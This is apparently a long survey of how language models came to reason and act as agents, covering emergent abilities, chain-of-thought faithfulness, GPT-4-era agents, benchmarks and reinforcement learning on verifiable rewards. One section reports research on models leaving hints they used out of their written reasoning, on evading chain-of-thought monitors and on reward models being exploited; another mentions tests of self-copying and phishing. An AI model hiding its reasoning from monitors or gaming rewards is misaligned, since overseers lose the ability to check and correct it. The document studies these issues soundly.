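Chain-of-thought prompting became a standard example of an emergent ability. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which shares its first author with the chain-of-thought paper, defined these as abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. On many tests, models scored near chance until they reached a certain size, then improved sharply. If abilities emerge this way, nobody can predict what the next model will be able to do just by extrapolating from earlier ones.

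Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of metric creates the jump. Suppose the answer to a sum has five digits and the test gives credit only if all five are right. As accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 70%, 90% and 98%, the score rises from 3% to 17%, 59% and 90%, so steady improvement can look like a sudden jump. When the researchers rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, most of the jump became a gradual improvement. With larger test sets, they found that the small models also did better than chance. More than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two metrics, one of which was exact match.

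The reply is convincing for many of the published curves, but it may not explain all of them. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tasks, models performed at chance until their text prediction passed a certain threshold, even when they were scored with continuous metrics.

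For paid work, the all-or-nothing metric is often appropriate, since a total with one wrong digit is wrong. A firm can therefore see an abrupt change in what a model is useful for, even though the model's underlying ability grew smoothly. The work of Schaeffer and colleagues offers a better chance of predicting that change, because firms can measure accuracy on individual steps before models start to complete whole tasks.

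### Whether the written steps are the real reasoning

A chain of thought can improve an answer and still misdescribe how the model reached it. Researchers call a chain faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. There were early signs that chains might not be faithful. Li and colleagues cite work in which prompts improved results even when their examples contained incorrect reasoning, so the model was evidently not just copying the logic in the examples.

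In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested whether the reasoning models write out reflects how they reach their answers. In one experiment, the right answer to every multiple-choice example in the prompt was (A). The models then chose (A) more often on the new question and gave plausible reasons for it, almost never mentioning the pattern. Biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36% across 13 tasks.

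Reasoning models give somewhat more accurate accounts of how they reach their answers, but these accounts are still unreliable. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers put hints about the answer into questions and examined the cases in which a model used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's did in 39%. A finance director who reads that an agent "matched every invoice by number and amount" should check this claim against the documents.

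A model can easily use a hint without writing anything, though. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that hard enough tasks are different because the model has to use the text as working memory. Their argument applies the theorists' bound on serial computation to safety. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) support it experimentally in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. They gave models harmful tasks that required written reasoning, and the models needed considerable help to hide what they were doing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* likewise reports that reading the chain can catch far more misbehavior than watching actions and outputs alone. The argument still has a gap, because a model may use the text as working memory in a way that doesn't match what a reader takes it to mean.

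Evidence is mixed on whether larger models rely more on their written steps. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut the steps short or inserted mistakes and checked whether the answer changed. On most tasks, larger models depended on their steps less. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) finds that larger models follow their steps more, regardless of how they were trained after pretraining. Both findings could be true if large models can do without their steps on easy questions but follow them closely on hard ones.

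OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models can solve more problems without writing out the steps as base models get better at predicting text, and with some changes of architecture. One such change is the looped transformer, which runs each token through the same layers several times and so can do more serial computation before it has to write anything. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) notes that GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses this design. Safety researchers soon said that Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text, according to Constantin (2026) in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

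Developers may be able to recover some of what they lose. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes extra training that makes a chain more informative about the output that follows it. The model gets no information about which behavior a monitor is looking for, so it has no particular monitor to learn to evade. The training largely restored chains that the researchers had deliberately made less informative, for example by compressing them. It also made ordinary models' behavior easier to predict from their chains on three safety benchmarks.

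## What changed with GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, fourteen months after Wei and colleagues' paper on chain-of-thought prompting. The model solved short problems much more often than its predecessor. Within weeks, programmers were running it in loops and giving it open-ended goals such as starting a business, but these early agents mostly failed.

### Scores against GPT-3.5

OpenAI tested GPT-4 alongside GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on research benchmarks and on exams written for people.

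| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 57.1% | 92.0% |
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| Uniform Bar Exam (out of 400) | 213 | 298 |
| AP Calculus BC (1 to 5) | 1 | 4 |
| GRE writing (out of 6) | 4 | 4 |
| AMC 10 mathematics contest (out of 150) | 36 | 30 |
| Codeforces programming contests (rating) | 260 | 392 |

The gains were uneven. GPT-4 wrote no better GRE essays than GPT-3.5 and did slightly worse on the AMC 10, a high-school math contest whose problems can rarely be solved by a standard method. Its Codeforces rating was still below that of 95% of human competitors.

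The GSM8K comparison is also not quite like for like. OpenAI prompted GPT-4 to write out its steps, listed no such prompt for GPT-3.5, and had mixed some of the benchmark's training problems into GPT-4's pretraining data. Huang, Chen and colleagues later gave both models the same kind of prompt in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). A newer version of GPT-3.5 got 75.9% right and GPT-4 got 95.5%, though they ran GPT-4 on only 200 of the 1,319 problems. The gap was about 20 points, compared with 35 in OpenAI's results. In both comparisons, however, GPT-3.5's error rate was about 5.4 times GPT-4's.

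The most famous claim about GPT-4 was that it outscored about 90% of people who take the bar exam, which US lawyers must pass to practice. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) objected that this percentile came from February sittings in Illinois, when many candidates are retaking an exam they failed in July. Tech Brew (2024) reports that against July candidates, GPT-4 ranked at the 69th percentile overall and about the 48th on the essays. Against first-time takers, Martínez estimates that it ranked at the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays. The researchers who made the original estimate rejected his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so*.

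The dispute is mostly about whom to compare GPT-4 with. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned the grading of the essays. Changing the comparison group doesn't affect the 85-point gain over GPT-3.5, which is the better measure of what changed between the two models.

### Where the improvement came from

OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, training data, training compute or training method, citing competition and safety. Any explanation of the improvement is therefore partly inference. The usual explanations are scale, training on code, instruction tuning and a longer context window.

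Scale has the best evidence. Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI's researchers fitted a curve to the results of much smaller models of the same kind:

L(C) = a × Cᵇ + c.

Here L is the model's error in predicting text, C is the amount of computation used in training, and a, b and c are constants. Since b is negative, the error falls toward a minimum of c as C grows. The curve, fitted to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, accurately predicted GPT-4's final error. A similar curve, fitted to models trained with at most a thousandth, predicted its success on a subset of HumanEval problems. More computation thus improved both text prediction and programming in a regular way, as long as the rest of the method stayed the same. But GPT-3.5 came from an earlier method, so the curve cannot show how much of GPT-4's improvement over it came from scale and how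 much from better data.

Training on code could plausibly improve general reasoning, because programs are long sequences in which each line depends on earlier ones. In *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), Aryabumi, Su and colleagues trained small models with and without code, and adding code raised scores on reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% in relative terms. But OpenAI had already trained GPT-3.5 on both text and code, so code can explain GPT-4's improvement over it only if GPT-4 was trained on more code or better examples. OpenAI has not revealed whether it was.

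Of the possible explanations, OpenAI directly tested only instruction tuning. It gave the multiple-choice sections of the exams to GPT-4's base model and to the version further trained on human feedback. The base model averaged 73.7% and the further-trained version 74.0%, so nearly all of the ability to pass such exams came from pretraining.

That result is weak evidence about agents, because a multiple-choice question barely tests a model's ability to follow instructions. The model only has to give a single letter where the prompt indicates. An agent has to keep to an unfamiliar format for dozens of turns while the text in front of it changes, so instruction tuning probably matters much more for agents. The base model's confidence in its answers closely matched its accuracy, but training on human feedback weakened that match, which makes it harder for users to tell which answers to check.

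GPT-4 could take in 8,192 tokens at launch, and some customers got a version that took 32,768, compared with about 4,000 for GPT-3.5. The larger context window does not explain the exam scores either, since exam questions fit easily into all three windows, but it made more difference to longer work. In the invoice job, sixty supplier documents of 400 tokens each come to 24,000 tokens, which only the 32,768-token version could hold.

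### Working from error messages

The scaffold can read a model's reply only if the reply follows a set format, so an improvement in formatting that a chatbot's users would barely notice can determine whether an agent works. If a single break stops the run, a model that breaks the format in 5% of its replies completes 13% of 40-turn runs, while one that breaks it in 0.5% completes 82%.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built *Voyager*, a GPT-4 agent that plays the video game Minecraft by writing programs. GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the character's position and possessions, then writes a program to carry it out. The scaffold runs the program and gives GPT-4 any error messages and reports from the game, such as how many planks are missing, so that it can rewrite the program. A second copy of GPT-4 looks at the character's state and judges whether the task is complete. After four failed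 rounds, the agent moves on to another task. Programs that work go into a library, where later programs can call them.

In one case GPT-4 wrote a program to craft an acacia axe, which Minecraft does not have. The program stopped with a message that no such item existed, and GPT-4 rewrote it to make a wooden axe from the same acacia planks. It had used the result of an action to correct a mistake, which is much of what an agent needs to do.

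The agent found 5.7 times as many different items when GPT-4 wrote the programs as when GPT-3.5 did. The ratio between the two models' HumanEval scores is only 1.4. The gap is probably larger in Minecraft because progress there is cumulative. A player needs wooden tools to get stone ones and iron tools to mine diamonds, so an early failure also blocks the later steps that depend on it.

The second copy of GPT-4 also mattered, since removing its check cut the number of items by 73%. This might suggest that GPT-4 could reliably find its own mistakes, but two other papers from 2023 seem to disagree about whether it could.

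Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, had GPT-4 write a program, write up to six tests for it and run them. If a test failed, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of what had gone wrong and tried again with the explanation in its context window. This raised its HumanEval score from 80% to 91%. (The starting point is higher than OpenAI's 67%, so the version or the prompt must have made a difference too.)

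Huang and colleagues found the opposite on reasoning problems. They asked GPT-4 to review its answer, describe any problems and answer again. Its GSM8K score fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 was more likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one than the reverse. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, one review cut its score from 75.8% to 38.1%, because many of the wrong options were plausible and the instruction to look for problems led the model to switch to them.

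The paper also explained why earlier work, including *Reflexion*, had reported gains on reasoning questions. Those experiments had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, so it reconsidered only its wrong answers and could not change a right answer to a wrong one. GPT-4's GSM8K score rose to 97.5% this way, but the method requires already having the answers the model is supposed to find.

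On programming, the two papers are compatible, because a test that runs and fails is evidence from outside the model. Shinn and colleagues checked this on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust:

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 60% |
| Explanations without tests | 52% |
| Tests without explanations | 60% |
| Tests and explanations | 68% |

Each eight-point difference is only four problems, but the pattern agrees with Huang's. Without tests, GPT-4 could not tell when a program was already correct, and it broke some correct programs. The tests also had to be reliable. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, 16% of the programs that passed GPT-4's own tests were wrong, compared with about 1% on HumanEval, and Reflexion lowered the score from 80% to 77%.

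Voyager's check also fits this account, because the copy of GPT-4 that did the checking could see the character's inventory. If the agent claimed to have made a shovel, the inventory would show whether it had. GPT-4 could use a fact that contradicted its work, but it was poor at finding mistakes by rereading what it had written. In the invoice job, showing it that a total didn't match the ledger would have helped, but asking it to double-check would often have been useless or harmful.

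### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

Two free programs from the spring of 2023 were designed to have GPT-4 carry out long projects with almost no human involvement. One was AutoGPT, by the game developer Toran Bruce Richards. The user typed a role and a few goals. On every turn, the program sent GPT-4 the goals, a list of available commands and the recent history. GPT-4 replied with its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and one command, such as searching the web or writing a file. The program ran the command and added the result to the history. Since the history soon outgrew the context window, AutoGPT also stored old results in a database and retrieved those that seemed related to the current step.

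BabyAGI, by the investor Yohei Nakajima, was shorter and simpler. It kept a list of tasks and repeated three requests to a model:

1. Do the first task on the list.
2. Given the result, write any new tasks that the goal requires.
3. Put the list in order of priority.

The original version had no tools except a database of its own results. If its list began with "collect the supplier documents", the model would have written a paragraph about collecting them, then treated that paragraph as a result in the second request. Nothing in the loop could detect that no documents existed. The loop also had no reliable end, because each finished task could add several more.

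AutoGPT did have access to the outside world, so its failures are more informative. Wang and colleagues adapted it to Minecraft, ran it on GPT-4 and gave it the same error messages and game reports as Voyager. AutoGPT took 92 rounds on average to make a wooden tool, compared with Voyager's 6, and never made a diamond one. They also put each agent in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four unfamiliar tasks, three times each. AutoGPT failed all twelve attempts, while Voyager succeeded in all twelve, and in eleven when tested without its library of programs.

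For this last test, the researchers had GPT-4 break the tasks into smaller goals for both agents. With the library also removed, the main remaining difference is that Voyager checks that it has met each goal before starting the next. AutoGPT could plan and read error messages, but it often had no reliable way to tell whether a step had worked. The value of d in the recovery formula from the section on errors was therefore too low. The exact numbers deserve some caution because the comparison comes from the team that built Voyager, which had to rebuild AutoGPT for a game it was not designed to play.

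Agents that got stuck repeating steps were also expensive to run. GPT-4 cost fifteen times as much as GPT-3.5, and an agent with no reliable test for success could keep adding charges until its owner stopped it.

### First scores on whole tasks

Researchers soon built tests in which an agent had to finish a job instead of answering a question. *WebArena* (2023) has 812 tasks on working imitations of an online shop, a discussion forum, a site for sharing code and a system for managing a store's web pages. A program checks whether the agent achieved the intended result. GPT-4 completed 14.4% of the tasks, and people completed 78.2%.

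*GAIA* (2023) asks questions that have short, definite answers but take several steps to work out, such as finding a document online and calculating something from it. *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) lists the early scores:

| System | Easiest level | Middle level | Hardest level | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 1.9% | 0% | 4.0% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 15.1% | 0.6% | 0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 14.6% |
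| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 91.0% |

Plugins were add-ons that let ChatGPT use other services, and in the third row a person chose suitable ones for each question. That choice added about ten points. AutoGPT, which had to choose its own actions, scored one point higher than GPT-4 alone and did worse on the middle level, so choosing the next action was evidently a large part of the difficulty.

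SWE-bench, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced in October 2023, uses 2,294 real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model must change the project's code so that it passes tests the model has not seen. Even when the researchers supplied the files that needed changing, Anthropic's Claude 2 solved 4.8% and GPT-4 solved 1.7%. When a simple search chose the files, Claude 2 solved 2.0% and GPT-4, which they ran on a quarter of the problems, solved none. HumanEval asks for one short function from a clear description, whereas SWE-bench requires a model to understand thousands of lines that other people wrote. The original SWE-bench setup also gave the model no chance to run anything and read the errors.

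The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, examined more alarming kinds of autonomy. OpenAI gave it early access to GPT-4 to test whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself to other computers. In preliminary tests, GPT-4 was ineffective at this without being trained for it. ARC's evaluation team, ARC Evals, then tested agents built on GPT-4 and Claude on twelve tasks, ranging from finding a password in a computer's files to carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person. It reported the results in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). The agents completed only the easiest tasks but made some progress on harder ones.

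Scores on the three public benchmarks have since risen a lot. On WebArena, part of the rise came from better scaffolds. *WebOperator* (2025) lists an agent that reached 35.5% with GPT-4 itself, so GPT-4 could have scored at least 21 points higher in 2023 with a better scaffold. An agent on GPT-4 Turbo reached 45.7%, and one on GPT-4o reached 53.0%. On GAIA, the best result in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) is 64.8%, by Claude Opus 4, but it is for the 165 public questions, while the early scores were for the private set. For SWE-bench, developers now mostly report results on Verified, a human-checked subset of 500 problems, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on it in November 2025. All of these results are about a year old or older, and stronger models have come out since.

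ARC Evals became an independent organization, METR. It has moved from the original twelve tasks to larger collections, which it uses to estimate time horizons.

### A threshold or a point on a trend

One reading of this record is that agents can work only if the underlying model is capable enough, and that GPT-4 crossed that threshold. Voyager is the best example, and the paper called GPT-4's advantage in coding a "quantum leap". Reflexion did nothing for StarChat-beta, a weaker open model that scored 26% on HumanEval with or without it. Shinn and colleagues concluded that the ability to self-correct emerges in larger, stronger models.

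Reflexion's other results make it hard to place the threshold at GPT-4. In a test of 100 questions about Wikipedia articles, the models were told after each attempt whether their answer was right. When they were also given the relevant text, Reflexion raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 57% to 71% and GPT-4's from 68% to 80%. GPT-3.5 could already use feedback, and gained slightly more from it than GPT-4 did.

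As with emergent abilities, gradual improvement could explain most of what looked abrupt. If each problem behind Huang's GSM8K scores has four equally difficult steps, GPT-3.5 gets about 93.3% of steps right and GPT-4 about 98.9%. If steps also fail independently, GPT-3.5 can complete 10 steps without a mistake half the time, and GPT-4 can complete 60. A programmer who needed 30 steps in a row would see the success rate rise from 13% to 71%, and might reasonably say that agents had started to work. On a job of 500 steps, both models would fail almost every time. On this view, each job length has its own threshold, and GPT-4 crossed the thresholds for fairly short jobs.

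GPT-4's long lead over its competitors seems to favor a sharper break. The research group Epoch AI combines nearly 40 benchmarks into a single score, which it describes in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. In July 2026, Epoch AI reported that GPT-4 had topped this index for roughly a year after its release, while the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's run in February 2024. Since then the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven*.

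A long lead can mean that a model was exceptional or that its competitors were slow. The Decoder reports that competition has since become much fiercer and that the jumps between successive leaders have become smaller, as one would expect when more companies release models more often. The record shows that GPT-4 was a large step forward, but not that progress followed a different course afterward.

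The timing of the later acceleration counts against the idea that GPT-4 opened a new era by itself. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index starts to rise 90% faster in April 2024, more than a year after GPT-4 came out. METR's time horizons show a smaller acceleration of 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning.

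METR's 2025 estimates suggest that GPT-4 was nonetheless ahead of the trend. They put the 50% time horizon at about 36 seconds for GPT-3.5 and five minutes for GPT-4, roughly eight times as long. METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown by a factor of 3.3 a year. Estimates for such short tasks are rough, but an unusually large step on a continuing trend fits the evidence better than a threshold does. Five minutes is enough to fix a short program from its error message, while the invoice job takes a bookkeeper five hours.

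## Training models to reason

GPT-4 could work through a problem in steps when prompted to, but prompting does not change the model's weights, so the model does not learn which chains of thought lead to correct answers. Developers can train a model to learn this by having it attempt thousands of problems, checking its answers with a program, and adjusting its weights to make chains of thought like the successful ones more likely.

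### Keeping the chains that worked

In *STaR*, short for "Self-Taught Reasoner", Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a model on its own reasoning. They started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and 9,741 multiple-choice commonsense questions that came with answers but no reasoning. Using a prompt with ten worked examples, they had the model write a chain of thought and an answer for each question. They discarded every chain that ended in a wrong answer and trained the original model on the rest. The improved model then wrote the next batch of chains, and the researchers repeated the cycle until scores stopped rising.

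GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples in the prompt and 60.0% after training on the answers alone. With STaR, it scored 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a model 30 times its size.

The model learns nothing from questions it always gets wrong, so the cycle eventually stalls. To get past this, the researchers showed the model the right answer, asked for reasoning that led to it, and trained the model on that reasoning as if there had been no hint. STaR also trains the model on the reasoning that comes before a lucky guess, even if that reasoning is wrong. On questions with five options, a model guessing at random is right a fifth of the time.

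### Rewards for outcomes and for steps

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI looked for a better signal. They trained reward models, which score another model's output, in two ways. Outcome supervision gives a whole solution one label based on whether the final answer is right, while process supervision labels each step.

The supplier's bill is for 48 units at $25, less 10%, plus $60 for delivery. A model might correctly write 1,200, then take off 10% and get 1,100 instead of 1,080, then add 60 and get 1,140 instead of 1,160. The two mistakes cancel out, so outcome supervision labels the solution correct, while process supervision marks the discount as wrong.

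People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 model-written solutions, stopping at the first mistake in each. The reward model learned to estimate the probability that each step was correct, and a solution's score was the product of these probabilities. Five steps at 98% each give a score of 90%. If one step drops to 20%, the score falls to 18%.

The researchers then had a version of GPT-4 write many solutions to each problem and used a reward model to choose one. The reward model trained with process supervision chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 competition problems. On 234 newer exam questions in mathematics and science, with 100 solutions per question, process supervision reached 72.9%, outcome supervision 63.8% and a plain majority vote 61.3%. The two large reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, but process supervision also did better in a smaller experiment where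 the solutions were identical. Earlier work by Uesato and colleagues had found little difference between the methods on grade-school mathematics.

Lightman and colleagues used their reward models only to choose among solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. Human labels are expensive, so later researchers looked for substitutes. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes two. One method samples many continuations from a given step and counts how many reach the right answer. The other gets labels from Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

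A process reward model is itself a trained model, so it makes mistakes, and cheaper labels do not change that. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports that such models usually fail on mathematics harder than the kind they trained on. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adds that a model under training can learn to exploit them, and that it is often unclear whether a single action by an agent was right. It is clearly wrong to calculate 1,200 less 10% as 1,100, but it is less clear whether an agent was wrong to open a supplier's file that turned out not to matter.

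### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

DeepSeek went back to checking outcomes, but with a program instead of a reward model. Its method has five steps:

1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem.
2. A program checks each one and gives it a reward, for example 1 if the answer matches and 0 if it does not.
3. The training software compares each reward with the average for the group.
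4. It adjusts the weights so that the better solutions become more probable and the worse ones less so.
5. The updated model moves on to new problems.

The third step gives each solution an advantage,

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

where r is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. If 2 of 8 solutions are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. A correct solution then has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Other results give different values:

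| Correct out of 8 | Advantage of a correct solution | Advantage of a wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to penalize |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success and strongly discourages a rare failure. When all eight solutions succeed or all eight fail, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. STaR had the same difficulty with questions that were too hard, but here it also arises with very easy ones.

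Every token in a solution gets the same advantage, including those in a wrong turn that the model later corrected. It takes many samples to distinguish the habits that lead to right answers. To keep any one batch from changing the model too much, the method, which DeepSeek calls group relative policy optimization (GRPO), limits how far a solution's probability can move in an update and penalizes drift from an earlier copy of the model. An older method, PPO, needs a second model, usually of similar size, to estimate how well a half-written solution is likely to turn out. GRPO uses the group average instead, so it doesn't need that model.

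### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI's o1 came first, in September 2024, but the company did not publish its algorithm. On the 2024 AIME, a 15-problem exam for strong high-school mathematicians, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74%. People preferred o1's preview version to GPT-4o by a wide margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some writing tasks.

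Four months later, DeepSeek published its training method. For R1-Zero, it applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first training it on example solutions. The prompt asked only for reasoning followed by an answer. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the right markers. For each update, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million solutions over 10,400 updates.

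R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its chains of thought also grew longer, although it wasn't rewarded for length, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. At one point it suddenly began to use "wait" much more often when reviewing a solution.

Only the reinforcement learning lacked example solutions. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the base model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and on web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add those answers.

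R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. For R1, DeepSeek started again from the base model and added several training stages. AlpacaEval, in the last column, covers general requests and measures how often a judge prefers a model's replies.

| Version | Training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on checkable problems | 77.9% | 24.7% |
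| R1, stage 1 | Thousands of readable example chains | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| R1, stage 2 | Reinforcement learning, with a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| R1, stage 3 | Selected solutions, plus writing and other general data | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1, final | Reinforcement learning with both automatic checks and reward models | 79.8% | 87.6% |

The extra stages added less than two points in total on AIME, and mainly turned a model that was already good at solving problems into a product people would want to use.

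Two years later, models score near the maximum on many reasoning tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 50.6% and o1 77.3% in one attempt. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 96.0% for the model of that name. Astra also scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a model finds its way around unfamiliar environments. OpenAI ran ARC-AGI-3 with its own setup, which changes two settings. It has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

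Astra has also contributed to research mathematics. For more than a decade, the best result on small gaps between primes was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the bound to 240, and Astra then helped prove a bound of 186. OpenAI attributes the model's abilities to years of work on pretraining as well as to reinforcement learning.

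### What more computation buys

A reasoning model can use extra test-time compute to write a longer chain of thought, write several chains, or search through candidates, using a score to decide which to keep. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy rose smoothly with test-time compute plotted on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain required much more compute than the one before.

The limit on solution length held back R1-Zero. Its accuracy jumped when DeepSeek doubled the limit to 65,536 tokens late in training. R1 writes less on easy problems than on hard ones, an adjustment that majority voting with a fixed number of answers can't make. DeepSeek acknowledges that R1 still overthinks some simple questions.

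o1's AIME score rose from 74% (11.1 of 15 problems) with one attempt per problem to 83% (12.5) with a majority vote among 64 attempts, and to 93% (13.9) when a learned scoring function chose from 1,000. If each attempt used 20,000 output tokens at GPT-6 Astra's list price of $50 per million, it would cost $1. Going from one attempt per problem to 64 would then add $945 to the cost of the whole exam and solve 1.4 more problems, while going from 64 to 1,000 would add another $14,040 for a further 1.4, even with a better way of choosing answers.

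Voting helped much less on GPQA Diamond, where 64 attempts raised o1's score from 77.3% to 78.0%. The score on the biology questions fell slightly. If a model lacks a fact or has learned a wrong one, it will tend to make the same mistake in most of its attempts.

Repeated failures also occur on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every task had been equally hard and every attempt independent, it would have solved 96% within four. Astra went from 88.0% to 99.2%, so it could solve almost all the tasks it failed at first.

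A good method for choosing among a model's answers can improve results as much as a better model can. OpenAI entered a version of o1 with further training in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest that allows 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points when software chose which answers to submit, partly by running tests. Choosing at random would have scored 156. When allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the model scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold, without selection software, because the contest's scoring identified the best submissions.

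*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) shows that search can help even a base model. Its method repeatedly rewrites parts of an answer and favors versions to which the base model assigns higher probability. On mathematics, programming and science questions, the method came close to the single-attempt scores of the same model after reinforcement learning, and sometimes beat them on subjects outside that training.

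Better training can also reduce the need for extra computation. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI estimates that Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

### New ability or greater reliability

If a base model can nearly match a trained one with enough sampling, reinforcement learning may not have taught it much that is new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this case in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base and instruction-tuned models with versions that had further training on verifiable rewards, using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. (Pass^k, by contrast, requires all k attempts to succeed.) If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

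1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The trained models solved more problems than the base models they were trained from when each had one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds of attempts, in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On Minerva, a set of technical problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

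Training can raise a model's average success rate in one attempt while lowering its pass@256, the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. Its average success rate in one attempt is 16%, and in 256 attempts it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises A to 90% but reduces B to zero, the average for one attempt rises to 45%, while pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

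Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores, so the researchers read the chains of thought for the hardest grade-school problems that a base model had solved. For 24 of 25, at least one chain was valid. Guessing is even less likely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests. The researchers also found that a base model assigned quite a high probability to its trained version's solutions, although they checked only two problems. Distillation, which means training on a stronger model's chains of thought, did let a small model solve problems that its base version could not.

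#### Longer training and harder problems

One reply is that the training was too short. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA researchers used about 16,000 GPU hours to train a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. Its scores improved by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. But these are single-attempt scores, which Yue and colleagues agree improve with training. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that prolonged training did extend the range of problems a model could solve, but that the gains shrank and sometimes reversed after thousands of steps.

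Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its chance of solving that problem at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is already almost 100%. More training on the problem can barely raise that chance, but it can make the model's solutions less varied, so that it fails other problems it could have solved. In their experiment, training from the 5th to the 20th pass through the data raised average single-attempt accuracy on two benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% but cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

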